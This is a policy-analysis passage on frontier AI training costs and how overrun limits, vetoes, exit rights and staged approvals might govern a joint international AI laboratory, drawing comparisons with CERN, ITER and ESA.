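The most expensive frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record training cost using a database from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times as high as in 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4. These estimates cover the chips and electricity for one training run, in 2023 dollars, and are very uncertain.

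A tenfold rise over that period means the record roughly doubled each year. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated faster growth, with the cost of the largest runs rising 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected such runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if that growth continued.

Companies' total computing bills are growing faster. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's bill triples every year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports similar growth from the company's own accounts, which show $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025. But these figures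 appear to cover all of Anthropic's computing, including the chips that answer customers' questions, so they are a poor guide to the cost of training one model.

Anthropic's models may be cheaper to train than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

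Researchers can convert operations into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price of a chip

In their study of two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed a chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 35% utilisation (the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice) and $1.50 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $120 million. At 15% utilisation and $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $560 million. Anthropic uses other chips, so this is only a rough guide, but most of its 2026 models probably cost less than the higher figure.

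Its largest models may have cost more. backslashN (2026) discussed Kaplan's figure in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, where another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for the biggest models to exceed 10^26 operations.

### What the price of a run leaves out

Before the final run, which produces the model a company releases, researchers test ideas in smaller runs, use existing models to generate training data and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development.

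| Company | Period | Research computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5,000 million | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The shares are estimates, so the dollar amounts for final runs, which are calculated from them, are estimates too. All three companies spent most of the money on something other than the model they released to customers, but three companies are too few to establish a rule.

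A published cost can therefore be accurate and still mislead. In its December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the full cost of developing the model.

The division between final runs and experiments also lets managers count failed runs as experiments. Suppose a lab spends $500 million on a run, abandons the result and succeeds at the second attempt for another $500 million. It can report one run on budget and record the failed one as research. CERN had a similar choice with the LHC's prototype magnets, which it first planned to charge to its general budget.

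The effect of an overrun in final training runs on the whole programme depends on those runs' share of research computing. If final runs take a tenth of research computing, doubling their cost adds only 10% to the total, and tripling their cost adds 20%.

**Staff.** Cottier and colleagues (2024) attributed 29% to 49% of a model's development cost to research staff, 47% to 67% to hardware and 2% to 6% to energy. A lab that left salaries out of its project accounts, as CERN did with the LHC, could omit almost half the cost.

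**Data.** Much of the text that developers use comes from the public internet, but they also buy licences and pay experts to write and grade answers. Some of these costs can arise years later. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts the company's total expenses that year at about $9.7 billion, including about $4.1 billion for training, so the settlement equalled more than a third of its training spending.

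The cost of a training run also depends on whether the lab rents or owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as estimates that spread the chips' purchase price over their useful life.

Owners have to decide how long that life is. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If a lab uses a whole centre for three months and spreads the upfront cost evenly over five years, the run costs $2.1 billion. If its accountants decide that the equipment will be obsolete after four years, the same run costs $2.6 billion, which is 22% more.

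### The same ability gets cheaper

The best models have become more expensive, but the price of any given level of ability has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of using a language model with a given level of test performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on that level.

The rate also varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* cites another estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. These are prices for using a finished model, so they don't directly show how the cost of training one has changed.

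For training, the more relevant figure is algorithmic efficiency, or how much computation developers save through better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates gains of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year. If chip prices stayed the same, a $300 million run would cost $50 million. Kaplan wrote that such progress has contributed most to the recent growth in models' abilities, which helps explain how Anthropic could train strong models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

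When the LHC or ITER ran late, the same machine became more expensive because its staff and site still cost money. An AI lab also has to pay its staff while it waits, but training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. If states had approved a particular level of ability as the scope, a late project might cost less than they expected.

Discovering the better methods behind these savings takes experiments, which already use most of the research computing. Labs that follow the leaders can copy some of what they learn, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

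Developers also rarely stop at the old level of ability. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that computing was getting much cheaper but use was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising. A lab could therefore reach its original goal for less than the approved cost and, in the same month, ask for several times as much for its next model.

### Overrun, extension or new project?

Suppose a council approves a training run of 100 million chip-hours at $2.50 each, or $250 million. The approval specifies the model's number of parameters and the amount of training data. Three things could then raise spending.

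| What happens | Extra chip-hours | Extra cost | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips fail or run slowly | 20 million | $50 million | Overrun of 20% |
| The run succeeds, and managers add more data | 20 million | $50 million | Added scope |
| Managers propose a much larger next model | 400 million | $1,000 million | New project |

Only the extra cost of the planned run is an overrun in the same sense as the extra cost of the LHC's magnets. The larger model is like a proposal for another collider. The states may reject it, but its cost does not mean that anyone misjudged the cost of the model they approved.

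An extension is harder to classify because it can look the same as an overrun in the accounts. The council would need to know whether the model had met its target when the planned run ended. If it had, the extra $50 million would pay for something new, like the additional instrument in the invented project of 1,000 million euros. If it had not, and managers continued training to reach the target, the $50 million would be part of the cost of the original goal.

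In a documented case from 2022, an international group of researchers extended the training of BLOOM, a language model, on a French public supercomputer. They first trained it on 341 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing had gone wrong with the run, but new research by other scientists suggested that models of this size needed more data, so they added 25 billion tokens, about 7%.

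Developers can also create a new model by training an existing one further. If the accounts list only the additional training, the new model looks cheap. To allow for this in their estimates, Denain and Wu counted a base model once even if the company also released a version with further training. A lab that described every such model as an extension could build something very different from what the council approved without proposing a new project.

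Falling chip prices also complicate the comparison. Suppose the run was planned to take 100 million chip-hours at $2.50 each, but it takes 125 million and the rental price drops to $2. The bill is still the approved $250 million, but at constant prices the run is 25% over budget. Managers would need to report chip-hours as well as money, and adjust the chip-hour figures whenever the lab switched to a faster chip.

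### How well can a lab predict the cost?

Engineers can calculate in advance how many operations are needed for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Most designs require about six operations per parameter for each token. The largest version of Llama 3, which the American company Meta released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the number Meta published.

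The cost per operation is less certain. Denain and Wu's highest estimate for a given run is almost five times their lowest, because they vary their assumptions about utilisation and chip prices. The developer knows much more, because its contract gives the price of its chips and it can measure utilisation in a short trial.

Developers can also partly predict what they will get for the money. A model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. According to Kaplan, researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

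Reinforcement learning, the stage that follows, is harder to budget for. The model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Denain and Wu assumed much lower chip utilisation for this stage, so the same number of operations costs more. Managers may also continue for as long as the model keeps improving, so they partly decide the stage's length along the way.

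Equipment failures are common but need not be very expensive. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because the software regularly saved its progress, the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Meta had found it harder to keep training going with an earlier model, OPT-175B, which used about a thousand chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced engineers to restart that run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 computers.

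The calculation itself can also go wrong. When Google trained PaLM, a model it described in 2022, the loss jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, engineers went back to a point shortly before the jump and skipped some of the data. They had to pay again for the steps they repeated, but didn't have to start from the beginning.

A run that finishes with a disappointing model can waste far more. In *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large runs for a model called Orion, and that both fell short of the researchers' hopes. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

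These cases show what can go wrong, but not how large overruns usually are. No company seems to have published both the approved budget and the final cost of a frontier training run. Flyvbjerg's figures for IT projects suggest that a few training runs could overrun enormously, but the figures come mostly from a different kind of work.

A single run is unlikely to last for years, however. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But it calculated that runs longer than about nine months would not be worthwhile, because a lab could get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. If a run falls far behind, managers therefore have good reason to abandon it and start another. The accounts would then show a cancelled run and a new one, and perhaps no overrun.

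### What does spending reveal about what a lab is building?

Money is a good guide to how much computing a lab will have. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a share sale, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. This is about 20 years of spending at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic clearly expects to use computing at a much higher rate.

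But the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two invented examples of how a company might divide its computing. In one, 66% goes to research that makes models more capable. In the other, the company has deliberately slowed down, so 20% goes to this research and 51% to serving customers. The total bill could be the same in both.

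Dean and Larsen want companies to record every job, including how many chip-hours it used, on which chips and for what purpose. They accept that a company could cheat under the basic version of their scheme, for example by mislabelling research. They argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional checks.

Anthropic has started to publish this kind of information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

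Even a complete record of computing would not show how capable a model is. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a lab can spend half as much on its next run and still get three times as much effective progress. backslashN worried that, for this reason, international agreements that monitor only large computing clusters could miss powerful models.

Loss measures more directly what the money has produced. In his December 2026 article, Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models since 2023. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, they included three unreleased models. The one from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Anthropic's best public model on a combined measure of ability. The company's accounts could not have shown this improvement.

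Kaplan warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at science or programming without changing the base model's loss, so a council would also have to test the finished model.

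## How would an overrun limit work in a joint AI laboratory?

No group of states has yet built frontier AI models under an overrun limit. Researchers have proposed joint laboratories with budgets and voting rules, but no rule for rising costs. Seven European countries launched a laboratory in December 2026 but still have to set up its legal body. Working out how a limit would operate means combining these plans with the rules that ESA and EUMETSAT already use.

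### What have people proposed?

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It describes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. The laboratory would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, including about 25 billion for data centres. The total first appeared in the think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (International Center for Future Generations).

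A board of national representatives would approve any significant scaling-up and receive quarterly reports. Votes would partly reflect each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The plan's chapters on governance, membership and funding set no overrun threshold. Its triggers for tightening oversight depend on the AI's capabilities rather than its cost.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches an American-led project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and eight other founding countries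 would share 15%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Budgets are not listed among the major decisions, so the other founders apparently could not vote down a cost increase.

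Forethought deliberately gives other countries a real say in only a few decisions, arguing that this makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. Its note gives no total budget. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far above the trend in Epoch AI's data. If a run costs $500 million in 2026 and the price doubles every year, a run in 2030 will cost $8 billion.

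*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The paper gives no budget or voting rules. MAGIC would stop building its systems if it could not prove them safe, however much it had spent on them.

The official plan is much smaller. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's statement *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Its initial funding will be more than 1 billion euros. Private partners have promised 800 million over five years, and the countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as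 the expected start.

*Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a laboratory that was due to launch in late March and appears to be EFAI. If so, EFAI was about eight months late before it had trained anything.

A hundred million chip-hours equals about 11,400 chips running for a year. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and a utilisation of 35%, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time. That is enough for roughly one training run of the size that Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

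These chip-hours are an in-kind contribution. If a run needs 25% more of them than planned, a national computing centre bears the extra cost, so a limit based on the laboratory's cash accounts could miss the overrun. ITER has the same problem with the parts its members supply.

| Proposal | Money | Votes | Overrun threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Partly weighted by investment | None |
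| Forethought's AGI project | No total | 52% for the United States | None |
| MAGIC | No total | Not specified | None |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion to start | For the founding states to decide | For the founding states to decide |

EFAI's founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for projects shared by at least three EU countries. According to the European Commission, the founding states of such a consortium write its governance rules into its statutes. EFAI's founding states could add an overrun limit and exit terms to the statutes before the laboratory signs its first large contract.

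### How soon would spending reach a limit?

If a laboratory's rate of spending grows by a factor of g each year, it passes a limit after t years:

t = ln(1 + limit) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a limit of 20% is written as 0.2. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, costs rise by 20% in ln(1.2)/ln(2.4) = 0.182/0.875 = 0.21 years, or two and a half months.

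Recent growth rates give similar results. The table uses the doubling of record training costs since 2023 and the faster growth of two companies' total computing costs.

| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Time to 10% | Time to 20% | Time to 50% | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Record training cost since 2023 | 1.7 months | 3.2 months | 7.0 months | 41% |
| 2.4-fold | Largest training runs, 2016 to 2024 | 1.3 months | 2.5 months | 5.6 months | 55% |
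| 3-fold | OpenAI's computing bill | 1.0 month | 2.0 months | 4.4 months | 73% |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's computing bill | 0.8 months | 1.6 months | 3.5 months | 100% |

ITER's council meets twice a year. At any of these rates, a laboratory that was exactly on budget at one meeting would be more than 20% over budget at the next. CERN's council typically meets every three months. If spending doubled each year, it would rise 19% between meetings that far apart. During a vote as slow as EUMETSAT's, which took 26 months, it would rise to four and a half times its starting level.

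These figures could mislead, because a proposal for a larger model is a new project, not an overrun. The formula fits a laboratory whose member states have approved a vague aim, such as staying at the frontier, and a fixed rate of spending. Such a laboratory would almost always be above its limit, so its council would vote repeatedly and learn little from the votes beyond the high cost of staying at the frontier.

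The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to money spent or to forecast spending. Suppose the states approve 30 billion euros for three years and expect to spend 10 billion a year. If spending starts at that rate but grows 2.4-fold a year, the laboratory uses up the 30 billion in about 18 months and passes a 20% overrun limit nearly two months later. But a realistic three-year forecast would already be about 146 billion on the day managers decided to keep pace with frontier AI development. A limit on the forecast would therefore send the decision back to the states before most of the money was spent.

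States can also use the formula to choose a limit based on how often they want to vote. If the cost of the largest run doubles each year, requiring a vote whenever a run costs twice as much as the last approved one leads to about one vote a year. A multiple like this suits AI better than a percentage designed for satellites.

### One laboratory, three kinds of limit

The lower end of the budget that Petropoulos and colleagues propose is 30 billion euros over three years, including 25 billion for data centres. If the five countries from the earlier example paid all of it, without private or EU money, A would pay 28%, B 22%, C and D 20% each, and E 10%, or 3 billion euros.

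After 12 months the managers have spent 12 billion and signed contracts for another 8 billion. They report that the same data centres and training runs will cost 37.5 billion at constant prices, an overrun of 25%. They still have to spend 25.5 billion, just over 1 billion a month.

If members have the right to leave on ESA's terms when the overrun exceeds 20%, E can leave at once, but it can't stop the others from continuing. It owes 2 billion, its share of the 20 billion already spent or under contract, instead of the 3.75 billion it would pay by staying.

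E's departure would probably do less harm than a departure from ITER. A fusion machine can't work with a tenth of its vacuum vessel missing, but a laboratory can buy fewer chips. With 10% fewer, a run planned for 100 days would take about 111 days. Even if A left and the laboratory bought 28% fewer chips, the run would take 139 days. Once the chips have been delivered, however, the laboratory can no longer reduce its order, and the remaining states have to pay for all of them.

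Forethought proposes that members buy equity, which suggests a milder option than leaving. E could stay but refuse to pay for the overrun, and its share would shrink. If the other members paid the whole 7.5 billion, E's 3 billion would give it 8% of the votes instead of 10%. Forethought doesn't discuss this use of equity, and its proposal fixes the founders' shares, so that rule would have to change.

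Requiring a unanimous vote for overruns above 10% gives E more power, but much later. Under EUMETSAT's rule for mandatory programmes, the other four can approve the first 3 billion of the overrun without E, but the last 4.5 billion needs E's consent. The laboratory spends slightly more than 1 billion a month, so the money it can get without E's consent lasts until about month 32. By then it has bought its data centres and trained most of its models, and E's refusal would stop roughly the last four months of work. If the vote took 26 months, it would end two months after the three-year programme did.

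The veto could have some effect sooner, because careful managers won't sign contracts they may be unable to pay. But E can't use it to stop the next training run, which may be what its government cares about.

The states could instead hold back part of the money and approve each larger run separately. Suppose they release the 30 billion in three stages of 10 billion, each paying for more chips and one larger run. Each new stage needs approval from two-thirds of the states, and those states must together provide at least two-thirds of the contributions. Blocking a run would then take any two of the five countries.

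In this version, the managers have spent 10 billion when they report the overrun, and they can't order the next batch of chips without a vote. If two states refuse, the laboratory keeps its first data centre and its first model, and the governments keep the other 20 billion. If the vote is late, smaller experiments continue and only the larger training run is delayed.

| | Right to leave above 20% | Unanimous vote above 10% | Approval before each larger run |
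|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Any state, for itself | Any state | Any two states together |
| What they can stop | Their own further payments | The last €4.5 billion | The next run and its money |
| When it takes effect | After month 12 | About month 32 | Before each run |
| If costs stay on budget | No new right | No veto | The states still vote |

If the laboratory buys in stages, suppliers may charge more for the smaller orders, and it could lose its place in the queue for chips. If this added 5% to the cost, the states would pay an extra 1.5 billion for two more control points, but they could still refuse most of a bad investment. That seems a reasonable trade when the cost has already risen 25% above the first estimate.

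The council would have to ration chip-hours as well as hold back cash, because managers could otherwise start a much larger run without asking for much new money. By Epoch AI's figures for a large data centre, about nine-tenths of the cost of a three-month run is equipment the laboratory has already bought.

The limit would also have to count all the training that goes into a model. Otherwise, managers could split a large run into several small ones, or keep extending a model the states had approved at a smaller size. ESA's treaty closes a similar gap by counting cumulative overruns.

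Forethought's proposed project has another way to stop work that doesn't depend on cost. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, so that the United States could not seize the project. If each founder could use a switch alone, it could shut down the laboratory without an overrun or a vote. It could also threaten to do so in any dispute about money, so the founders would need to agree in advance on when anyone may use the switches.

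### What does a departing state keep?

A state that leaves an ESA programme can't take part of a satellite with it, but an AI model is a file, so a state leaving a joint laboratory could take a complete copy without depriving the others of theirs.

If states could do this, they would have a good reason to leave right after a successful run. In the staged version of the example, E would pay 1 billion towards the first stage, take the model and not pay for the remaining two stages. The other four states could do the same, and the laboratory might end after one run even though all five wanted a second.

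The copy would lose value quickly, because better methods would soon make a similar model much cheaper to train. A government that wants a strong model for its own ministries may still find one year of good use enough. Each copy also gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

What E could keep would also depend on how the laboratory releases its models. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that it publish its less risky models for anyone to use, license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms in return for funding, and sell access to the most dangerous ones as a service while keeping their weights.

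A state that left could still use the published models, as could states that had never joined. Its firms might keep their licences if the contracts allowed it, but the laboratory could cut off their access to a service on the day the state left. A government would therefore lose least by leaving while the models were weak, and most once they were powerful enough for the laboratory to keep to itself. This means that a state worried about the most powerful models would find it hardest to leave once the laboratory had built them.

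At EFAI, it may be easier to decide what a departing country keeps, since Élysée describes the laboratory as non-profit and based on open science. A departing country would presumably keep whatever EFAI had published. It would lose its say in the research and its access to the other countries' computers.

Forethought proposes stronger protection. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and nobody could open a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so if four left with their parts, the other five could not open their own models. In the five-country laboratory, four states would have to agree, so two departures would lock out the remaining three.

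The states can prevent this by requiring new encryption before any departure takes effect. They would also have to delete the old copies, because former members could otherwise combine their parts of the old key to open them.

The treaty would also need to cover withdrawal during a training run. Suppose E leaves on day 90 of a 100-day run after paying nine-tenths of its share. A strict cut-off date would give E no rights in the finished model. If rights depended on membership on the day the run began, E could use the model but would have to pay the last tenth. The second rule seems fairer and removes a reason to argue over a few days.

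Half of the computing in Forethought's project would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The data centres can't be moved, so if a host left, the other members would need a right to keep using the site or to receive compensation. ITER's treaty avoids this problem by not letting its host withdraw. Knowledge is harder to control, because researchers will remember how they trained the models. Petropoulos and colleagues even count scientists taking techniques home as a benefit of membership.

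### What if a stronger model costs less?

A joint laboratory could build something its members did not expect without exceeding its cost limit. Suppose the states approve a training run for 600 million euros, and before it starts the researchers find a method that needs only a third of the computation. They could train the planned model for 200 million, or spend the full 600 million on a model that would have cost 1,800 million with the old method. The second model could be far more capable than the planned one, but there would be no overrun, so no state could leave or use a veto.

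Limits on computation have the same weakness. MAGIC's ban on outside development would apply to runs above a certain number of operations. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that such thresholds may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper, and they propose lowering the threshold over time.

If methods improve sixfold a year, a joint laboratory would have to lower a threshold of 100 million chip-hours to about 17 million after one year and 3 million after two. A rule meant for one or two large runs a year would then cover many ordinary experiments, and the council would have to vote on them or stop enforcing the rule.

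Requiring approval before each run works better if the model's expected ability can trigger a vote, as well as the run's cost. Before training, managers could tell the council how the new model's forecast loss compares with that of the model the states approved. A much lower loss would require a vote even if the run was cheap, and the council would still need tests of the finished model before anyone used it. The think tank's plan for European AI already has triggers of this kind for changing its governance, and the participating states could apply them to spending as well.

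Defenders of cost limits can answer that nobody designed them to judge what a machine might do. ESA's 20% rule determines when a government may stop paying, not whether a satellite is useful or dangerous. In the example laboratory, the states must raise 7.5 billion euros however good the models are, and E needs to know whether it owes a tenth of that.

A limit also gives the states a reason to check the accounts. To apply it, they have to decide whether a failed run counts as research, whether salaries are included and who pays for extra hours on a national computer. Managers who expect an outside estimate find it harder to hide a bad result. All of this remains useful as AI methods improve.

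The states could use the same accounts to have managers report large savings as well as overruns. If a run costs 20% less than planned, either the estimate was too generous or the methods have improved faster than expected. Delegates would want to know which, and to decide what happens to the money. In the example, managers who saved 400 million could put it into a larger run without exceeding the budget. In 2025, Europe's delegation at ITER wanted the same say over unspent money.

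The objection still has some force, because delegates have little time and may assume that a laboratory within its budget is under control. A strict cost limit also rewards managers for finding cheaper methods, which benefit taxpayers but also help anyone who wants to build a more powerful model within the same budget. Governments that mainly fear dangerous AI would get little protection from a cost limit. They should negotiate approval rules based on a model's abilities before they negotiate the overrun percentage.

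### What would a delay cost?

Rivals keep working while a council votes. If each year they double their spending on the largest run and methods improve sixfold, the effective size of that run grows twelvefold a year. A laboratory that stood still would fall behind by a factor of 1.9 after three months, 3.5 after six months, and more than 200 after 26 months.

This is close to the worst case, because a laboratory can learn from its rivals while it waits. If it could copy every improvement in method, it would fall behind only because of the growth in spending, by a factor of 1.4 after six months and 4.5 after 26 months. The real gap is probably between these estimates, since companies publish some methods and keep others secret.

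How much a delay matters depends on what the laboratory is for. MAGIC would have no legal rivals in its member countries. Forethought wants a monopoly partly so that the project has room to slow down, and argues in its note that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. The think tank's European laboratory would be trying to catch up with American companies, so every lost month would matter. EFAI's founders want research that is too long-term for private investors, so a delay should do less harm.

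Pausing the training run itself costs little, because engineers can later resume from the last saved point. Halting a half-built collider is more expensive, since its contractors leave and the site still needs maintenance.

But a saved run becomes obsolete. After six months of sixfold annual improvement in training efficiency, the laboratory could train the same model from the beginning with about 41% of the original computation. If more than 41% was left when it paused the run, starting again would take less computation than finishing the old one.

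| Length of pause | Computation needed to start again | Start again if the run was |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64% of the original | Less than 36% complete |
| 6 months | 41% of the original | Less than 59% complete |
| 12 months | 17% of the original | Less than 83% complete |

The calculation assumes that the laboratory can use all the new methods, so it may overstate the case for starting again. Even so, states unsure about a training run lose less by postponing it than CERN's members would have lost by postponing the LHC.

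The equipment is the expensive part. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. If 8 billion of the first 10 billion euros in the example went on chips, the chips would lose about 170 million euros in value each month, and leaving them idle for six months would waste 1 billion. The laboratory can avoid most of this waste by using the chips for experiments or safety tests, or by renting them out, which the think tank already proposes for spare capacity. It would be harder to keep researchers who had joined to train large models and could find work with a rival.

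In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed another kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan for legislation, frontier laboratories would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The model's strength would trigger the wait, even if the model had cost less than expected. Every laboratory under the law would have to wait, so none would fall behind the others by doing so. The wait would also end on a known date, unlike a delay for a vote that depends on 30 parliaments.

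A joint laboratory could use the weeks of Amodei's wait to test the new model, update the cost estimate and vote on the next run, although the wait itself would give governments no say over who pays. If the laboratory's council met every six months, a 90-day wait would include a regular meeting only about half the time. The states would therefore have to agree to hold special sessions and to send delegates who could commit their governments without consulting them first.
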